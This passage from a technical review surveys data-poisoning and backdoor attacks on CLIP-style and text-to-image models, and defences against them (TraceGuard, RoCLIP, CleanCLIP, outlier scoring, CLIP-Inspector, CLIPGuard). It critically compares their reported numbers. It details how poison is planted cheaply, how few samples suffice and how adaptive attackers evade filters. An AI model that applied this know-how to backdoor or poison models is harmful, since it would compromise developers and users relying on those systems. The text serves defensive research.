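where $F$ extracts image features in a text-to-image model, $d$ estimates how visible the change is, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The result still looks like a dog to people, but the text-to-image model learns from it as if it showed a cat. All the poisoned images also push the model in the same direction, so about 100 are enough for a high success rate.

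Shan and colleagues set the filter to reject 10% of clean LAION pairs. It caught 89% of the mismatched pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's samples. Removing the detected ones lowered the Nightshade attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points, because 159 of the 300 planted samples remained.

They suggest that the perturbation changes the text-to-image model's features but has little effect on the features of the model that computes similarity, so a poisoned image of a dog still matches a caption about a dog. Poor transfer between models usually protects a detector, but in this case it helps poisoned images get past the filter.

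The test probably overstates how well the ordinary web filter works. LAION's pairs had already passed a similarity threshold, so rejecting another 10% of them requires a stricter one, assuming a similar scoring model. An attacker can also plant more samples to replace those the filter removes. Getting 1,000 mismatched pairs past a filter that catches 89% would take about 9,100 pairs, and getting 100 Nightshade samples past one that catches 47% would take about 190.

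Replacing every caption with one from an image-captioning model did not help much either. The new captions still tended to name the poisoned concept, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 points. Shan and colleagues suggest that a filter designed to respond to the same features as the text-to-image model might detect Nightshade, but they did not build one.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned training data that makes a text-to-image model add a logo to its pictures without any trigger in the prompt. The attacker blends the logo naturally into existing images, for example as part of an object. The edit barely changes the similarity between image and caption, and the paper concludes that an attacker can easily get past a CLIP filter by starting with images that already score high. Human reviewers and GPT-4o also rarely noticed the manipulation.

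### Comparing each pair with the rest of the dataset

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test of similarity filtering so far. The test covered 19 poisoning set-ups for training CLIP-style models, image encoders, and models that answer questions about images or describe them, but no text-to-image models. On average, the filter caught 36.5% of the poisoned samples and removed 4.6% of the clean ones.

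That average combines six set-ups in which the filter caught over 93% of the poison with 13 in which it caught at most 26.3%. It caught none of the poison from Shadowcast, an attack that teaches a model to confuse two concepts through plausible image-text pairs. One of the six successes is in doubt. The filter caught 97.7% of the poison from an attack called BadCLIP in the main results, but 2% in a separate experiment in the same paper, at a similar false-alarm rate. The two experiments may have used different versions of the attack.

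Li and colleagues argue that judging pairs one at a time misses what poison needs in order to work. A small number of samples can change a large model only if they reinforce one another, and this may leave a pattern across the dataset even if every pair looks plausible. Their own filter, TraceGuard, looks for such patterns with frozen CLIP encoders. One of its six measures takes the ten images most similar to image $i$, the set $\mathcal N(i)$, and checks whether their texts also resemble the text of $i$:

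$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)} v_i\cdot v_j,$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length 1. A low value means that similar images come with different texts. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the dataset, or for a phrase whose removal makes a text fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks all samples on combinations of these measures and removes a group that ranks high on several of them. It chooses the size of the group without knowing how much poison there is.

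TraceGuard caught 98.4% of poisoned samples on average and removed 5.4% of clean ones. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the measure of attack success was at most 1% after training on the cleaned data. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, however, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned samples, but the attack success rate stayed at 94.0%. The rate fell to 1.55% when the researchers removed every poisoned sample.

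They also tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew about it. In a trigger-word attack, alternating between two wordings cut the share of poison caught to 12.7% and raised the ASR with TraceGuard in place from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another attack, changing both images and texts hid 99% of the poison but reduced the ASR without a defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. The second result supports the argument that poison cannot easily hide its shared pattern and stay effective, but the first shows that it sometimes can.

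TraceGuard also removes clean data. It discarded 5% to 10% of the samples in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% in a mixed one. A bigger obstacle to using it on web data is that it may work only when the poisoning rate is high. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison for one attack, TraceGuard missed the attack at all four rates they tried below 5%. Nightshade, by comparison, used 300 poisoned samples among 100,000 clean ones, or 0.3%.

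## Poisoned and backdoored CLIP models

If poisoned pairs survive the filters described above, a CLIP-style model trained on them can acquire a backdoor. Any detector that uses the model's encoders may then fail whenever an image contains the attacker's trigger. Perturbation attacks on CLIP work without poisoning, but they require the attacker to compute a change to the image, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker use a pattern chosen before training.

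### Why scraped training data is exposed

Contrastive training uses far more image-caption pairs than anyone can check by hand. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that developers scrape these pairs from the web and train on them without human review. Automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious noise but is not designed to stop attackers, so anyone who can post captioned images online can try to plant malicious pairs in the training data.

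Planting poisoned samples can also be cheap. Dataset builders usually distribute links to images instead of the images themselves, so whoever takes over an expired web domain controls what later users download from it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset this way would cost about US$10, and poisoning 0.1% about US$10,000.

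The threat from poisoning depends on how many bad pairs an attack needs. Earlier attacks that kept the labels correct typically required poisoning about 1% of an ordinary classifier's training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 4 million images among CLIP's 400 million training pairs, which is hardly realistic.

### Three bad pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis showed that attacking contrastive training takes far fewer poisoned examples. They tested two attacks, both of which pair images with mismatched captions. The targeted attack makes the model misclassify one particular picture as a class the attacker chose. The backdoor attack uses a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image as its trigger.

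They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on two datasets, Conceptual Captions and a subset of YFCC, and then used the models as zero-shot classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Attack | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Share poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Backdoor | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

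For the targeted attacks, the success rate is the share of 32 trained models that assigned the attacker's class to the chosen picture. With so few models, the difference between 40% and 20% could be partly due to chance. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack.

The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data, at least up to a point. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to about a million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. These datasets were all much smaller than CLIP's training set, so it is uncertain how many poisoned pairs it would take to backdoor CLIP itself. If the 0.01% rate still applied, it would take 40,000.

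Larger models were easier to backdoor. An image encoder with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. Capacity that helps a model learn rare concepts probably also helps it learn a rare trigger.

A successful backdoor changes how the encoder arranges images in its embedding space. In one of these models, two random images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, but 0.78 when both contained the trigger patch. The encoder had learned to respond mainly to the patch.

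The backdoor sometimes affected zero-shot classification but not a linear classifier trained on the same model's frozen features. Carlini and Terzis don't explain this difference, but it suggests that detectors comparing images with texts, such as MCM and WinCLIP, could be more vulnerable than those that train a classifier on the embeddings. Xu and colleagues used a backdoored CLIP to clean another classifier's training data and found that the backdoor did not spread to that classifier.

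In 2021, Carlini and Terzis defended publishing the attack partly by saying they knew of nobody yet using such models where security mattered. By 2022, LAION's detector and Stable Diffusion's safety checker relied on CLIP to filter images.

### Later attacks

Later attacks use less conspicuous triggers or reach the model at another stage.

- Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training pairs with triggers such as a photo filter, a slight warping of the image or a faint overlay, and these succeeded on 76% to 84% of triggered images with a ResNet-50 encoder.
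- BLTO, an attack designed for contrastive learning, succeeded on 98.3% of triggered images with the same encoder but only 13.2% with a vision transformer.
- BadCLIP, a 2024 attack on CLIP-style models, succeeded on 98% to 99% of triggered images in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*.
- TrojVQA, originally an attack on models that answer questions about images, succeeded on 96% to 98% in the same tests.
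- Another 2024 attack, also named BadCLIP, leaves both encoders unchanged and hides the backdoor in learned prompts, with a success rate above 99% according to Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*.

These rates are not directly comparable because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on data with 10% of the images poisoned, a thousand times the share in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment.

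### RoCLIP: breaking up suspicious pairs during training

RoCLIP is designed to keep the model from learning false pairs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, observed that early in training, the similarity between an image and its caption rises more slowly for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. Thousands of ordinary pictures of deer with captions about deer change the model in the same direction, whereas a picture of a deer with a caption about a truck has no similar pairs to reinforce it.

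RoCLIP keeps a changing pool $P$ of caption embeddings, about 2% as large as the dataset. In every third pass through the data, it ignores each image's own caption and instead trains the image embedding $u_i$ to match the closest caption in the pool:

$$v_{\mathrm{nn}(i)}=\arg\min_{v\in P}\|u_i-v\|$$

For the poisoned deer, the closest caption is probably about deer, or at least not about trucks. The other passes use the original captions. Throughout training, RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images and varies the wording of the captions.

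Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP on 1 million image-text pairs. Targeted attacks succeeded on 2 of 16 target images, down from 15, and a backdoor's success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by nearly a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%, although the paper describes RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as similar to ordinary CLIP's. Linear classifiers trained on the model's features improved on nine of ten datasets.

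The image and text alterations contribute much of the benefit. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, they alone lowered the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%. Adding the caption pool mattered more for targeted attacks, where it lowered the success rate from 12.5% to 0%. But it also lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1%.

### CleanCLIP and the dispute over fine-tuning

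CleanCLIP, also from 2023, is meant to remove a backdoor after training. Yang and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning the poisoned model on a clean part of the training data, with a contrastive loss within each modality added to the one between images and texts. The added loss compares images with images and texts with texts, so it does not reinforce false links between a trigger and a caption.

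Yang and colleagues argue that defences of this kind do not work during pre-training. They adapted CleanCLIP and another fine-tuning defence to that stage and report that both were highly ineffective. This does not show that CleanCLIP fails during fine-tuning, the stage it was designed for. CleanCLIP assumes that the developer has data known to be clean, which someone training on unchecked web data lacks. RoCLIP cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished model and lacks the resources to retrain it.

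Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CleanCLIP as a repair for models that had already been trained, with mixed results. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered the success rate of a simple patch attack from 93% to 9% in one of the paper's tables and 12% in another. Attacks that used a physical object as the trigger still succeeded 62% of the time, and TrojVQA 94%. However, they describe CleanCLIP as using strong image augmentation and mixtures of images, which differs from Yang and colleagues' description, so the two papers may have tested different procedures.

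Outside results for RoCLIP are also worse than its designers' own. Huang and colleagues compared it with SafeCLIP, which first trains each encoder separately and then divides the data into safe and risky pairs. (SafeCLIP is unrelated to Safe-CLIP, the encoder that suppresses explicit content.) The last column shows Huang and colleagues' own defence, which removes outliers from the data and retrains the model. All figures are attack success rates on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 encoder.

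| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, with true captions | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Faint overlay | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, one target class | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several target classes | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
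| Targeted attack on one picture | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues reported that RoCLIP reduced the success rate of a faint-overlay attack to 0.33%, but Huang and colleagues measured 51.4% with the same defence. Both tests poisoned about 0.1% of the training pairs, but Yang and colleagues used 90 poisoned pairs among 100,000, while Huang and colleagues used about 2,300 among 2.3 million. The attack in Yang and colleagues' test was also weaker, with a success rate of only 28% before any defence. This fits Carlini and Terzis's finding that the number of poisoned pairs matters, and it means that small experiments can make a training defence look better than it is.

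### Finding poisoned pairs by local density

Huang and colleagues' method looks for poisoned samples in sparse parts of the embedding space. The developer first trains a CLIP model on the whole dataset, including any poison, and then uses it to compute the embeddings. For each image, the detector draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and finds the $k$ embeddings closest to the image's own, usually with $k=16$. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the score is

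$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

This is the simplified local outlier factor, a general-purpose measure that predates CLIP. It is close to 1 when the surroundings of $q$ are about as crowded as those of its neighbours. If the sixteenth-nearest neighbour of $q$ is 0.9 away, but its neighbours' sixteenth-nearest neighbours are 0.6 away from them, the score is 1.5 and the image is suspect.

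A variant called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the estimated local dimension of the data. In ten dimensions, a radius 1.5 times as large encloses about 58 times the volume, so the same ratio indicates a much larger difference in density than it would in low dimensions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DAO and the original score gave nearly the same results on ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: AUROC of SLOF | ViT-B/16: attack success | ViT-B/16: AUROC of SLOF | ViT-B/16: AUROC of $d_k$ alone |
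|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Patch, with true captions | 95.0% | 97.1% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 69.2% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 99.6% | 41.4% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Faint overlay | 75.9% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 98.7% | 36.2% | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Targeted attack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 95.7% |

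Detection is close to perfect with ResNet-50 and less reliable with the vision transformer. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data even if the developer then trains a different encoder on it.

To clean a dataset, they remove the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest. Scoring the pairs in Conceptual Captions takes 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. The dataset nominally has 3 million pairs, but they could download only 2.3 million because many links had expired. Training the model that produces the embeddings takes about 100 GPU-hours, and retraining on the cleaned data takes about as long again.

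Nearly all the pairs that the method removes are clean. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the dataset contains about 230 poisoned pairs, and the method discards about 230,000 pairs to remove them. This hardly affects accuracy, which in the patch test was 17.0% on ImageNet before cleaning and 16.2% after. One reason is that many of the outliers were worthless anyway, such as placeholder pictures saying that an image is no longer available, paired with the missing image's caption.

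### An apparent backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. The highest-scoring images included many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset, a larger share than Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor.

To test whether models had learned these pictures as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make any image match the caption. They started from one of the cake pictures and adjusted the pattern and its position by gradient descent. The resulting pattern made 92.4% of ImageNet images match the caption in the researchers' own model. A pattern found the same way succeeded on 98.9% of images in a public OpenCLIP model trained on a related dataset of 12 million pairs.

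An optimised pattern can also fool a model that has no backdoor, so Huang and colleagues ran a control with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption. Two attempts produced patterns that worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of images. The gap between these rates and the cake result supports their interpretation, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the control started from random values and the cake search started from a real cake picture. Starting the control from a shark picture would have made it more convincing.

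### Must poisoned samples be outliers?

Local-density detection assumes that poisoned samples lie in sparser regions than clean ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rarity of poisoned samples. The trigger draws poisoned images together, away from other images with similar content. If poisoned images are rare, a random batch contains few of them, so most of a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours must be clean images, which are far away.

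Their experiment with different amounts of poison shows that rarity is only part of the explanation. Every row except the last used the patch trigger and 16 neighbours. The values in the second column are calculated from the batch size.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images expected in a batch | AUROC of $d_k$ alone | AUROC of SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
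| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00% | 99.87% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 63.00% |
| 10%, with 256 neighbours | 205 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the batch contains about a hundred other poisoned images for any given one, so all 16 of its neighbours could be poisoned too. Detection is still almost perfect, so poisoned images must also be farther from one another than clean images are from their neighbours. Their rarity doesn't guarantee this. The result covers only one trigger, and another might produce a tighter cluster.

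SLOF fails at 10% because it divides a point's distance by its neighbours' distances. Once the neighbours are poisoned too, their distances are just as large, so the ratio moves towards 1. An attacker could try to exploit this by planting more poison, but that takes far more effort, and the defender can respond by counting more neighbours.

The assumption is also weaker for clean-label poison, where the captions are true, because the image's content and the trigger both pull it towards the same region, where many clean images lie. With ResNet-50, a threshold that catches 95% of this poison also flags 11.2% of clean pairs, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary patch attack. However, the clean-label attack needed seven times as much poison, and it succeeded only 19% of the time with the vision transformer.

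An attacker can sometimes make an attack harder to detect without weakening it. With the vision transformer, the faint overlay succeeded on 95.8% of images, and a SLOF threshold that caught 95% of the poison would also have flagged 62.7% of clean pairs. A threshold on the plain distance $d_k$ that caught the same share would have flagged only 0.07% of clean pairs. The poisoned images were still isolated, but SLOF measured their isolation poorly. The best score depends on the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know which trigger to expect can't be sure which score to use.

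An attacker can also choose a target class that resembles what the pictures show, so that a poisoned image has less far to move. This limits what the attack can achieve, since getting a dog classified as a cat is less useful than getting a forbidden image classified as harmless. Yang and colleagues tested this approach against RoCLIP, which relies on a related assumption about poisoned captions. They report that the defence still worked, but the test was small, with eight pairs of similar classes, such as dogs and cats or footballs and basketballs, and 15 poisoned samples for each pair.

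Huang and colleagues' own adaptive test gave the attacker control of the training process, which a data poisoner does not have. The attacker added the SLOF score of the poisoned samples to the training loss,

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}+\text{SLOF}(u'),$$

where $u'$ is the embedding of a poisoned image, so that training would move these images into denser surroundings. SLOF's AUROC rose from 99.86% to 100%. Huang and colleagues explain that a sample would have to look normal in every random batch the detector might draw, which they consider computationally infeasible.

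The result is weak evidence of security. As in MirrorCheck's first adaptive test, the adaptive attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one, which suggests that the optimisation failed. The test also doesn't represent a real attack, in which the poisoner would design pictures and captions that end up among clean ones when the defender trains normally. A test of such an attack would have to report both how many samples escaped detection and how well the backdoor still worked. Li and colleagues' tests of TraceGuard, which reported both, suggest that evading detection usually weakens the backdoor, but nobody has shown that it always does so enough to make an attack useless.

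### Inspecting a finished model

A user who receives a finished model may have no access to its training data, and the encoders may look untouched. Jindal and colleagues consider a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's classes by prompt tuning. The provider uses CoCoOp, which freezes both encoders and trains a small network to produce part of the text prompt from each image. A dishonest provider can train this network to produce a very different prompt when the image contains a faint trigger. The trigger barely changes the image embedding, but the new prompt shifts the text embeddings so that the attacker's class matches best. Checks for a corrupted encoder find nothing because both encoders are the original ones.

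CLIP-Inspector instead searches for a trigger. For every class $c$ on a list of candidates, it looks for one perturbation that would make unrelated images fall into that class:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Bigl[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

Here $D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the candidate classes, and $s_c$ is the image's similarity to the prompt for class $c$. The inspector then applies the perturbation to other images and records how often the model assigns them to class $c$. A class is suspicious if its perturbation works often and was easy to find. The inspector combines these two measures into one score per class, standardises the scores within the model, and reports a backdoor if the highest score is at least 2 standard deviations above the average. This is also an outlier test, but it compares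 classes instead of training samples.

Jindal and colleagues trained 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973. Two older methods for reconstructing triggers, Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, had AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.687. Both search for triggers that change only a few pixels, but some of the triggers in the backdoored models are spread faintly over the whole image.

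The three errors were a false alarm on a model for aircraft types and missed backdoors in models for textures and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to classes that are hard to tell apart even without an attack. The paper's counts for individual classes also imply that CLIP-Inspector flagged one of the 47 correctly judged models because of the wrong class.

The false-alarm rate is particularly uncertain because only ten models were clean. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The inspector's list of up to 50 candidate classes also always included the attacker's target, an advantage it might not have in practice. Scanning 50 classes takes just under an hour on one A100 GPU, so scanning 1,000 could take most of a day.

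The reconstructed trigger can also help repair the model. A user who has some labelled images can add the trigger to copies of them and briefly fine-tune the model on those copies with the correct labels, which teaches it to ignore the trigger. Across five attacks, this lowered the average success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

Jindal and colleagues' adaptive test shows a more plausible trade-off than Huang and colleagues' test. The attacker trained the model to classify images with slightly altered triggers correctly, so that only the exact trigger would work and an approximate reconstruction would fail. This lowered the attack's own success rate from 98.5% to 64.4%. The reconstructed triggers also became about 20% less effective, but Jindal and colleagues report that the inspector still reliably detected the backdoors. They tested only this strategy,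 and a 64% success rate would still be enough for many attackers.

### Removing the trigger from each image

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's defence, CLIPGuard, tries to erase the trigger from incoming images without changing the model. It needs only the model's embeddings, so it could protect a user who reaches CLIP through a company's API.

1. It divides the image into a grid, masks each cell in turn, and measures how far the embedding moves, $\|e_i-e_0\|$, where $e_0$ is the embedding of the full image and $e_i$ that of the image with cell $i$ masked.
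2. It runs a segmentation model on the most sensitive cells to outline possible triggers.
3. It paints over each outlined region with plausible background and scores the region by how far the embedding moves and how much the image's similarity to its best-matching texts falls.
4. It keeps the repainted version of every region whose score exceeds a threshold.

The main result comes from a test on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with one target class and 10% of the fine-tuning images poisoned. The table shows the attack success rates. CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP and PAR all fine-tune the model.

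| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | CLIPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.18% | 12.12% | 7.15% | 11.60% | 4.13% |
| Overlay | 99.40% | 19.50% | 12.84% | 2.13% | 5.92% |
| Physical object | 99.80% | 62.30% | 32.69% | 42.40% | 4.56% |
| Average | 97.46% | 31.31% | 17.56% | 18.71% | 4.87% |

CLIPGuard has the lowest average, mainly because the other defences do badly on the physical object, which is a distinct region that CLIPGuard can cut out. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. For the physical trigger, clean accuracy with CLIPGuard is 58.37% in one table and 52.37% in another, compared with 57.60% without a defence. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. Some loss is expected because covering the main object in an ordinary photograph also moves the embedding and lowers its similarity to the best text, so the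 score cannot fully distinguish a trigger from the thing the picture shows.

The models in this test also seem to have been poor classifiers. Without any defence, they classified only 56% to 62% of clean images correctly when choosing among ten ImageNet classes, whereas the original CLIP of the same size reaches 68.3% when choosing among all 1,000. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data may have damaged them, so the results might not apply to a backdoored model that still classifies clean images well.

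CLIPGuard also lowered the success rate of attacks that put misleading text in images from 95.6% to 3.1%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy classify this as a backdoor attack, but it requires no poisoning, since CLIP already responds to writing. The result suggests that CLIPGuard removes any small region that strongly influences the embedding, whether or not someone trained the model to respond to it. Processing takes about a second per image on the ImageNet subset.

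CLIPGuard depends on the trigger being in a limited region. If the trigger warps the image or covers it with a faint pattern, like the triggers hidden in learned prompts, removing any single region may not restore the correct class. CLIPGuard did well against overlays, but the paper does not test it against warping, the prompt-based attack, or an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could spread the trigger's influence evenly enough that masking any one cell changes little.
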